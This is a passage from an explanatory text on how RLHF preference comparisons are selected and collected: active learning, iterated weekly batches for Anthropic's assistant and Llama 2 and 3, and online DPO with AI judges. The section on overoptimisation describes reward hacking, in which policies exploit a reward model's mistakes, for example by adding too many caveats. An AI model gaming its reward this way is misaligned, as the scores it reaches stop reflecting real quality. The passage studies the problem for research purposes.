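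They therefore trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble's error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three models. With 42 models it was at most 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error.

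The ensemble's average predictions were still fairly reliable. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred that summary roughly 70% of the time. But the ensemble couldn't distinguish between uncertainty caused by too few labels and uncertainty caused by disagreement among judges.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the models in the ensemble were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and in which half of the comparisons they learned from. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of labels a reward model needs, but it may also prevent the variety that makes an ensemble's disagreement informative. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately, or using methods that imitate an ensemble of thousands of models.

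Their experiment may underestimate what selection can do. Summarization is a narrow task, so random comparisons may already cover it well, and the program could only choose from pairs that someone else had put together. A better choice of 4,096 labels also could not have raised accuracy by much, because a reward model of the same size trained on the full set of comparisons agreed with labellers only 62% of the time.

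### Better results with fixed features

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, computed uncertainty from a formula instead of using ensembles. They used an existing language model to turn each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers, and trained a small neural network to predict the reward from them. They then applied D-optimal design to the network's last layer, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. One version also accounted for the information in all the comparisons collected so far.

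One study compared eight ways of choosing comparisons, using three language models of two to eight billion parameters and Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Each round drew 500 prompts at random, with ten responses per prompt, which makes 22,500 possible pairs. The program kept 20,000 of these at random, then chose 125 to 1,000 of those for labelling. The prompts were therefore still random, and only the pairs were chosen selectively.

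The two D-optimal methods gave the best results and varied least between runs. The measures were how well the reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. The paper charts the savings but gives no specific percentage.

The labels came from existing reward models, because human labels would have cost too much. This may have made the task easier, because a reward model's preferences come from one consistent set of scores, while people can disagree about what makes a response good.

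It also allowed the program to compare responses to different prompts. People would find such questions strange, because they would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre apology. All the selection methods improved in the runs that used these comparisons.

| | Gleave and Irving | Das and colleagues, film reviews | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | A sentiment classifier | Existing reward models |
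| Measure of uncertainty | Mainly disagreement in an ensemble | Fixed features of the responses | Features in the last layer of a small network |
| Candidates per label | 16 | The whole remaining pool | 20 to 160 |
| Result | No significant gain | 250 selected pairs beat 2,000 random pairs | D-optimal methods did best |

The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Better measures of uncertainty could explain the later results, but so could cleaner labels or more candidates to choose from. Repeating the D-optimal experiment on the human comparisons that Gleave and Irving used would help separate these explanations.

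Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal design is a poor fit for preferences because it favors comparisons that make estimates more precise, even when the order of two responses is already clear. Suppose the estimated difference in score is 5 for one pair, give or take 3, and 0.5 for another, give or take 1. The estimate for the first pair is less precise, but that pair's first response is almost certainly better. In the second pair, either response could be better. Their simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the higher result. Here the results are −2 and 0.5, so it asks about the second pair.

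In theory, Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than one based only on precision. They consider *d* unrelated pairs in which every score difference is 1 except for one small difference, ε. The precision-based method needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, those expressions give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report that their method needed fewer labels than existing methods on synthetic data and real preference datasets.

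Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly, however small the difference. In this example, the method saves labels by using about half of them on a pair where a mistake would lose only 0.1 points of reward. As in the snorkelling problem, a policy may gain little from getting such pairs right. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

The researchers also disagree about which rule a developer should use. Shen and colleagues recommend a method that Zhao and Jun consider unsuitable, and both groups report improvements. Together, the studies suggest that a reward model can sometimes identify useful comparisons in advance, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular rule will work on a new dataset.

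### Waiting for answers

An adaptive rule can use only the answers that have already come back. If a vendor delivers one batch a week for six weeks, the developer can update the rule at most five times before the last batch goes out. Shen and colleagues found that their D-optimal methods worked better with smaller batches, and they recommend retraining often, because retraining their small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes. At one batch a week, though, collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 would take 80 weeks, or about a year and a half.

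Teams also can't easily postpone the labelling until they have better questions. According to Lambert, vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and customers have to book popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance.

Discarding early batches would cause a further problem for adaptive selection. The selection rule would choose the second and third batches using a reward model trained on the first, which is among the data the team is most likely to discard. If the team discarded the first batch because of poor quality, its labels would still have influenced which questions the later batches contained. With randomly chosen questions, the team could replace the discarded data with new random comparisons, and the other batches would be unaffected.

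Selection can also make each label less reliable. A rule that selects near ties would collect more of the difficult comparisons that people tend to disagree on. Careless labellers would also be harder to spot, because careful labellers would disagree more often too.

The compute needed to score pairs depends on the method. Gleave and Irving needed 42 copies of a language model to reach a correlation of 0.36, while methods that use fixed features can score thousands of pairs with little compute. On a $500,000 labeling contract, using 10% fewer labels would save $50,000, which would pay for a good deal of scoring.

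Delayed answers are a problem only for methods that need them to choose the next question. Das and colleagues' practical algorithm could have produced its whole list in advance, and a vendor could work through that list as easily as a random one. Weekly deliveries therefore don't explain why developers stopped selecting questions altogether.

### Data that outlast a model

Developers often use comparisons to train models that didn't exist when people made the judgments. Gleave and Irving trained DeepMind models on comparisons collected for OpenAI's models, and Das and colleagues trained a Google model on Anthropic's data. Comparisons that one model selects to correct its own weaknesses may be less useful for training a model with different weaknesses.

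Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this on text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They used three types of model: a support vector machine that classified texts by the words they contained, a convolutional neural network, and a recurrent neural network. Each model started with a small random sample and then selected more texts to label. The researchers trained all three types on each resulting dataset and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size.

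Models beat random sampling in 60.9% of the reported cases when trained on texts they had selected themselves, but in only 37.5% when trained on texts another model had selected. The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy on customer reviews after training on 20% of the available texts.

| Model that selected the reviews | Selection by uncertainty | Selection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
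| None (random sample) | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| The convolutional network itself | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Support vector machine | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Recurrent network | 71.5% | 65.2% |

The potential loss in accuracy here is much larger than the gain. Selection improved accuracy by less than one point at best, but reviews that the recurrent network selected by disagreement reduced it by almost nine points. Reviews selected by the support vector machine transferred without trouble, so changing models is not always harmful.

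Selecting data worked better on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Selected data consistently beat random data there, whether or not the model had selected the data itself, though usually by about a point or less.

Lowell and colleagues also show why the 60.9% figure matters to someone who has to choose a method in advance. At least one selection rule beat random sampling in 75% of their combinations of model, dataset and sample size, but the winning rule changed from case to case. Even a minor choice, such as which pretrained word representations the networks started with, could change the results considerably.

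These models were small, were trained before large pretrained language models were common, and assigned categories instead of predicting preferences. Modern reward models may differ less from one another. If Gleave and Irving are right that models with the same pretrained starting point make similar errors, an ensemble of them is less informative, but comparisons selected by one should be useful to another, at least until the developer moves to a new pretrained model.

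Distribution shift also makes comparisons less useful over time, whether or not anyone selected them. A developer who collects new comparisons for each new family of models has less reason to care whether the old ones transfer.

### Evaluation and auditing

Developers can use random comparisons to evaluate a reward model as well as to train it, if they keep some out of training. Suppose a pool is 80% easy pairs and 20% near ties, and a reward model gets 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the near ties right. Its accuracy on a random sample will be about 87%. If a selection rule raises the share of near ties in the sample to 80%, the same model will appear only 63% accurate.

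Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be sampled, as long as they know the probabilities. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs gives most of the pool no chance of being sampled, so no weighting can recover the missing part.

A fair test can use a separate random sample. A sample of 1,000 comparisons estimates an accuracy of 87% to within about two percentage points, and it is less than 2% of the size of a dataset like the final Reddit one. The need for a fair test therefore doesn't justify collecting every comparison at random.

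Finding out whether selection was worth the effort takes much more labelling. Lowell and colleagues point out that the developer needs a fairly large random training set for comparison, and labelling one defeats the purpose of selection. A small trial at the start isn't a reliable substitute, because a selection rule that helps early on may not help later.

Adaptive collection also makes some statistical guarantees harder to obtain. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm chooses its questions in rounds, using earlier answers. Before producing the final reward model, it collects new answers to all of these questions, because the formula for the margin of error assumes that the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers. This roughly doubles the number of labels from the main rounds. Their simpler algorithm skips this step but doesn't have the same general guarantee.

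A random sample is also easier to audit. Anyone who has the pool and the sampling procedure can check whether a type of prompt appears as often as it should. With adaptive selection, an auditor also needs every version of the reward model used to choose a batch, because an unusual group of prompts might come from the model's uncertainty, a mistake in the code, or the answers of one bad labeller.

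### Which reasons the laboratories gave

The researchers who built these systems gave only some of the reasons for accepting random comparisons. The others are inferences from later experiments or from how vendors work.

| Reason | Status |
|---|---|
| Labels cost about as much as computing, so saving more of them brings diminishing returns | Stated by Christiano and colleagues about Atari |
| Selecting pairs by disagreement made some tasks worse | Reported by Christiano and colleagues, who still hoped for a better rule |
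| Live collection was hard to build, debug and check | Stated by Ziegler and colleagues, as a reason for batches and not for random choice |
| Ensembles of language reward models estimate their own errors poorly | Inferred from an experiment published in 2022 |
| Weekly deliveries leave little time to adapt | Inferred from Lambert's account of vendors |
| Selected data may suit later models less well | Inferred from experiments on text classification |
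| Random samples are easier to evaluate and audit | Inferred |

The argument about cost was much weaker by the time developers were paying people to read long texts. The evidence about ensembles came too late to influence the datasets of 2019 to 2022, unless the laboratories had unpublished results. Gleave and Irving wrote in 2022 that they knew of no earlier work that had fine-tuned a language model on human feedback and tried to select what people judged. As far as the published record shows, developers had stopped selecting comparisons before anyone tested whether selection worked for language models.

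## Repeated batches drawn from the current model

Even a well-chosen fixed set of comparisons becomes less useful as training goes on, because the policy soon writes responses unlike any that the judges saw. This change is called distribution shift.

Suppose that, for the earlier question about the South African president, the judges saw only answers with up to two caveats and usually preferred the one with more. The reward model might learn that each caveat adds half a point. This predicts the judges' choices well, but it also gives an answer with ten caveats five extra points, so the policy learns to add too many. The dataset has no comparisons showing that people dislike such answers.

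### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

A wrong score matters only if the policy writes the response. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If sixteen responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, it will overrate the top-scoring response by about 1.8 points on average.

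Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm done by optimising too far against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons that the large model had labelled, then optimised responses against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of *n* samples.

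At first the true score rose along with the small model's score. Then it fell while the small model's score kept rising. For the best of *n* samples, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score then peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 gives 0.75, about the same as picking the best of six. The researchers settled on the formula after tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

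This decline suggests that a reward model makes systematic mistakes about the responses that heavy optimisation produces, although random errors with an unusual distribution could also cause it. Simple random errors would not cause it, because if they varied as much as true quality did, half of every gain in score would be real and true quality would keep rising.

Training on four times as many comparisons worked much better, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. The KL penalty, which usually holds the policy near its starting point, acted only as a way of stopping early. It did not improve the true score that the policy could reach at a given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

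In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found signs of the same problem when the labels came from people. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Both halves contained the same kinds of responses, so this test could miss mistakes that the two models shared.

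The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists distribution shift and reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's mistakes) among the "central concerns" of RLHF.

### One round of the remedy

The 2017 experiments had already shown that asking every question at the start worked badly, and Ziegler and colleagues had proposed repeated batches as a practical alternative to live labelling. One round of that procedure goes as follows:

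1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask judges which response is better.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
4. Fit a new reward model to the combined set.
5. Train a new policy against that reward model, and use it to start the next round.

In the example, the trained policy might now write one answer with ten caveats and another with six. The judges prefer the one with six, and the new reward model can learn that a few caveats help but too many are annoying. The old comparisons are still necessary, because a reward model trained only on the new ones might learn that fewer caveats are always better, and the next policy would then drop the useful caveats too.

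Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this procedure over four rounds, each with comparisons for 1,000 instructions. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The gap between apparent and true performance tended to shrink from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every variant they tested.

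Some of the gap may persist because each reward model learns from the previous policy's responses but scores the next policy's. New rounds make the reward model less outdated, but it starts to become outdated again as soon as policy training resumes.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Variety may not be the only reason, because by the fourth round the combined set was also about four times as large. Starting each new policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early mistakes.

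The same loop can train systems that do more than write text. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked an agent to build towers from various objects. The researchers ran two rounds of collecting feedback, retraining the reward model on old and new data, and training a new agent. The researchers did not settle how best to alternate between collecting feedback and training.

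### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues used repeated batches to train a general assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the models about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. During the project's last phase, about five weeks long, the researchers updated the policies roughly once a week.

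They called this "iterated online" training, but noted that their use of "online" was unusual because they trained new models in each round instead of continuously updating the same ones. In the terms used here, these were iterated batches. The table shows the three sources of their helpfulness data and how often the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on comparisons left out of its training.

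| Source of responses | Comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The top-scoring of several samples, usually sixteen | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated about once a week | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model was trained on data from all three sources, yet it was least accurate on the newest responses. The researchers took this as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. So a developer who measures accuracy only on the latest batch could see it fall while the reward model is improving.

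Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would leave crowdworkers comparing similar text. To limit this, the researchers let them talk to several versions of the model at once, from different rounds and points in training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policies to earlier ones trained without the weekly data, but the final policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a second test on two policies with the same training settings and about the same amount of data. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

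This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters, not only the number of labels. It is weaker evidence about the weekly updates in particular. Only a third of the mixture came from them, and another third came from picking the top-scoring sample, which needs a reward model but no new policy. Each policy was also trained on prompts from its own dataset, so the prompts differed too. And the researchers thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of the responses.

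Collecting fresh responses also can't make up for asking crowdworkers the wrong question. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated advice on anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. For the safety data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour and had chosen the *more* harmful response at each turn. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and the reward model's training data lacked examples of thoughtful replies to difficult requests. More batches collected this way would not have filled that gap. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

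### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta used the same approach with far more data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, almost ten times as many as each round in the 2026 simulation by Asghari and colleagues. The batches grew as Meta hired more annotators and they worked faster, so the last three weeks supplied 45% of the data.

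For "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different versions of the model. The researchers warned that a reward model can quickly become inaccurate if it isn't trained on responses from the latest chat model, so they collected new comparisons of that model's responses before each round of tuning. They produced five successive versions of the chat model this way.

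For the first four versions, they used the reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned the chat model on the winners. They added reinforcement learning only after that. At one stage they trained each version only on winners from the version before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. This is another reason to keep old data, although the old data here were training examples for the chat model, not comparisons.

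To check for exploitation, the researchers also scored the models with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no sign that the models were improving by one measure and not the other, and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence from Bai and colleagues' test, which used equal amounts of data. Each new Llama 2 version benefited from more comparisons as well as newer ones, so its improvement doesn't show how much the newer ones helped.

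### What a near tie is worth

The annotators also graded their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the alternative, using the last grade when they were unsure as well. Over the 14 batches, the share of comparisons in the lowest grade rose sharply and the share in the highest fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the models improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

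Comparing two responses of nearly equal quality provides very little information about which is better. When their scores differ by 2, a judge picks the better response about 88% of the time, and the judgment gives someone who has no idea which is better about 0.47 bits of information. When the scores differ by 0.2, the judge picks the better one only 55% of the time, and the judgment gives about 0.007 bits. It would take about 65 judgments of the closer pair to provide as much information as one judgment of the other.

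A near tie can still be useful if the two responses are very different, as in the earlier example of facts and caveats, but not if they are almost the same. Halving every difference between the responses' features reduces the Fisher information about each feature's weight to a quarter.

As training makes a model's responses more alike, near ties between similar responses should become more common, and these are less useful than near ties between different responses. The lowest grade in the Llama 2 data covers both kinds, so the growing share of comparisons with that grade doesn't show how much information the later batches lost.

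The researchers tried to get more out of the clear preferences by adding a margin to the reward model's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen response, *y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one, and *m* is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose the chosen response already scores 2 points higher. Without a margin, training widens the gap with a weight of 0.12. With a margin of 3, which the researchers tried for the highest grade, the weight is 0.73, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The table shows how often their helpfulness model predicted the annotators' choices.

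| Annotator's grade | No margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 54.3% |

The margin had little effect on the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy depended much more on the grade, and on near ties it was only slightly better than chance. The researchers considered accuracy on the clearer pairs most important for improving the chat model, which makes sense because choosing the slightly worse response in a near tie does little harm.

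Some developers discard near ties. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference, and Meta went further with its next model. These teams paid for labels they didn't use, while uncertainty sampling, one of the selection rules Gleave and Irving tested, deliberately selects such pairs. Discarding them also gets more expensive as models improve. If the share of discarded comparisons rises from 20% to 50%, each remaining one costs 60% more.

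### Six rounds for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining, each with new comparisons. After every round, Meta's researchers gave annotators access to several models and showed them responses from two of the models for each prompt. The models could differ in their training data and methods, so one might be especially good at code, for instance. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use.

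Annotators could improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. This gave some prompts three ranked responses: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. Edited responses can show the reward model better answers than any the current policy would write. Picking the top-scoring of sixteen samples, as Anthropic did, serves a similar purpose, but it can only find responses that the model already produces.

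The researchers fitted the reward model to all the comparisons available in each round, but trained the policy by DPO mainly on the latest batches. This kept the DPO data closer to the policy's outputs at the time. For both purposes they kept only pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better" or "better". They also dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

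In each round, the researchers also used the reward model to choose one fine-tuning example per prompt, usually from 10 to 30 responses sampled from the best recent model. A mistake in the reward model could therefore affect the policy through these examples, even though DPO itself doesn't use a reward model.

### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Lambert writes in his 2026 book that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also reports that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public collections for training models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

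*RLHF Workflow* credited Claude and Llama 2 with showing that repeated collection improves models, but already noted in 2024 that outsiders couldn't fully access the data, models and training details behind those results. This lack of access makes it difficult to repeat tests like Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets on the systems where the answer matters most.

Some comparisons no longer need a human judge. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes prompts with a constraint that a program can check, such as a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter *g*. The developer generates one poem with the constraint and one without it, and labels the first as better. Unlike a reward model, a check like this works equally well on responses from any policy, so it doesn't become outdated as the policy changes.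 But it covers only the constraint, so a policy could satisfy it with a terrible poem.

In other cases, a language model does the judging. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an openly available reward model, language models received nearly the same labelling guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples of labelled pairs. Newer models replaced some of the weaker judges during the project, so the quality of the labels could change from one stage to the next, as it can when a company changes its annotators.

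These examples show what developers can use instead of human comparisons, but not how far the large laboratories have moved to automatic checks or written grading rubrics for their own assistants.

### In what sense the questions are adaptive

In iterated batches, earlier answers affect later questions because they shape the policy that writes the next responses. But an active learner would also skip questions whose answers it could already predict, and iterated batches don't. If the policy writes one good answer and one that is plainly wrong, the judge still sees both. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this approach passive exploration, because new kinds of responses turn up only through the policy's randomness. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain kind of response, a batch of 5,000 pairs has only a 1%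 chance of including one, however much the reward model would learn from a judgment of it.

The method partly resembles the older interview programs. In the rental-car experiments, the best strategy was to ask about the car that the program currently recommended and its strongest rival. In iterated batches, judges likewise compare responses that the system would currently give, since the responses come from the policy itself. This keeps judges from spending time on responses that no user will ever see. But the method doesn't search for a rival, and the second response is usually another sample rather than one chosen because it might change what the policy does.

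When annotators write their own prompts, the questions can adapt without any retraining. In Anthropic's chats, the response that a crowdworker chose became part of the conversation, so each choice affected the next question within minutes. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses could also see what had failed and try something else.

Developers also directed the prompts by hand. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers made prompts more complex as the model improved and aimed them at areas where it lagged. These choices were adaptive, but they targeted weaknesses in the policy, which are not always places where the reward model is uncertain. A chat model may be bad at rhyming even though its reward model can easily tell which of two poems rhymes. More comparisons of poems would then barely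 improve the reward model, and the developer would do better to train the policy on good poems.

Pairing responses from two different models comes closer to choosing comparisons for how informative they are. Different models tend to write more varied responses than one model does, so fewer pairs should be near ties caused by similarity. Touvron and colleagues chose this method to increase diversity, and when they paired an old version with a new one, they could use the same comparisons to check whether the new one was better. However, at least one of the responses may come from a model other than the one being trained, so some of the data is on-policy only in Lambert's looser sense.

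Still, nobody estimates what a judgment of two particular responses would add. Before collecting any labels, a developer could decide to pair responses from different models and then follow that rule throughout. Earlier answers would change the models that write the responses, but not the rule for pairing them.

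## Continuous collection with automated judges and product users

Weekly batches are slow because people have to read the responses. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, training had to pause whenever contractors fell behind. Developers can now get labels faster from language models, which can compare two responses in seconds, and from product users, who react to responses without being hired to do so.

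### Online direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to refit, so a new comparison can change the policy immediately. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used this to collect labels at every training step, with a language model as the judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure:

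1. Take a prompt from a fixed pool.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which response is better.
4. Update the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

The loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

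where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the fine-tuned model at which it started. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a new kind of score. A response scores highly if the policy has become more likely to write it than the starting model was, and β sets the scale.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the gap between the scores is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. If training makes the chosen response *e*<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) times as likely and the rejected one less likely by the same factor, the gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the predicted preference is 88%. In a response of 200 tokens, making each token about 5% more likely is enough to produce a factor of 22,000.

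The offline version uses the same loss, but its pairs come from a dataset collected before training, often from other models. It processes them in an order that doesn't depend on the policy's current outputs.

This matters because the loss depends only on the gap. The policy can also reach a gap of 2 by making the chosen response *e*<sup>10</sup> times less likely and the rejected one *e*<sup>30</sup> times less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which a fixed dataset may not have judgments for. In the online version, the judge will soon evaluate those responses if the policy starts writing them often.

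Guo and colleagues' procedure also works with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, whose formulas appear in *BPO* (2024). DPO always pushes the scores further apart, but with less force as the gap grows. IPO pushes toward a gap of 0.5 and pulls the scores back together if they go past it. SLiC stops pushing once the gap reaches 1.

### Language models as judges

In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that training on online feedback from a language model beat both offline training and ordinary RLHF. They could also change what the policy learned by rewriting the judge's instructions. A team that wants shorter answers can edit the judge's prompt instead of writing new guidelines for contractors and waiting for new labels.

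He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that asking a language model only for a choice discards information that could help train the policy. They report that language models' scores agreed with human judgments more consistently than the models' choices did, whereas people often compare more reliably than they score. Their method fine-tunes the policy with weights based on those scores, and it did better than Guo and colleagues' method when judged by GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-Bench. Both evaluations rely on a language model as judge, so they are weaker evidence than a human evaluation would be.

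Developers often fine-tune a policy on examples written by one model, then train it further on comparisons judged by a stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes the improvement from the second stage almost entirely to the weakness of the model that wrote the examples. If so, better examples might have achieved much the same result without any comparisons.

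An ordinary reward model can also be the judge. The researchers behind *RLHF Workflow* couldn't afford human labels, so they trained a reward model on public comparisons and used it in place of people. They suspected that this works because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy does. Starting from Llama-3-8B, they ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each:

- The current policy wrote several responses to each prompt (the paper gives both 8 and 16), half of them at a higher sampling temperature to increase variety.
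- The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair.
- DPO trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far, continuing from the previous round's policy but keeping the original fine-tuned model as π<sub>ref</sub>.

The comparisons therefore arrived in batches, but no batch had to wait for a person. The table shows results on three conversation benchmarks. The offline version trained on an existing dataset.

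| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

The repeated rounds performed about as well as offline DPO on academic tests such as mathematics and coding. The researchers could raise the AlpacaEval score to almost 45, but the academic scores then dropped significantly, so they released the model with the lower AlpacaEval score.

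Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several responses is almost the opposite of active learning. This is the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts with the most confidence, and the reward model also supplies the label, so the label can't correct it. The pair is useful because it gives the policy a clear example of what to do more and less often.

Strong judges are still expensive enough to limit their use. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit for performance, but the researchers consider it impractical for language model training. Instead, a second copy of Haiku did the routine scoring and received written feedback from the expert during training.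 The expert model's time is now scarce, so the question of which responses to have the expert judge returns even without people.

### Why fresh responses help

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, online training did better than offline training with a preference model as the judge. This result isn't obvious, because the judge was fitted to the same fixed comparisons that trained the offline policy.

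They used four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a large model's preferences as the truth. That model had 11 billion parameters, while the policy and the preference model had 770 million each. At the same distance from the starting policy, online training generally gave better responses than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for the summaries and the helpful dialogues than for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline method probably does not explain the gap.

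They then tested five others.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a policy that had finished online training | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
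| Preference models recognise better responses more accurately than offline policies do | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its writing | Preference models were more accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
| The loss function causes the gap | Fine-tune on the winner of each pair and ignore the loser | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

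The most revealing test shuffled the saved pairs. Offline training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly, but when they were in random order, most of the advantage disappeared. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy, only from one close to it.

The third test measured judging and writing separately. Offline policies identified the winner in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs. Online policies did so less than half the time but still wrote better responses. Offline training also made the dataset's winning responses much less likely, as in the example where both responses lose probability.

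None of the five explanations was enough by itself, but the results partly supported the first. When the researchers fine-tuned only on winners, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the difference between shuffled and ordered data also narrowed on two of the three tasks tested, though the results on Chatbot Arena data were less clear. These findings are of little use to a developer, who would have to run online training to obtain the shuffled data.

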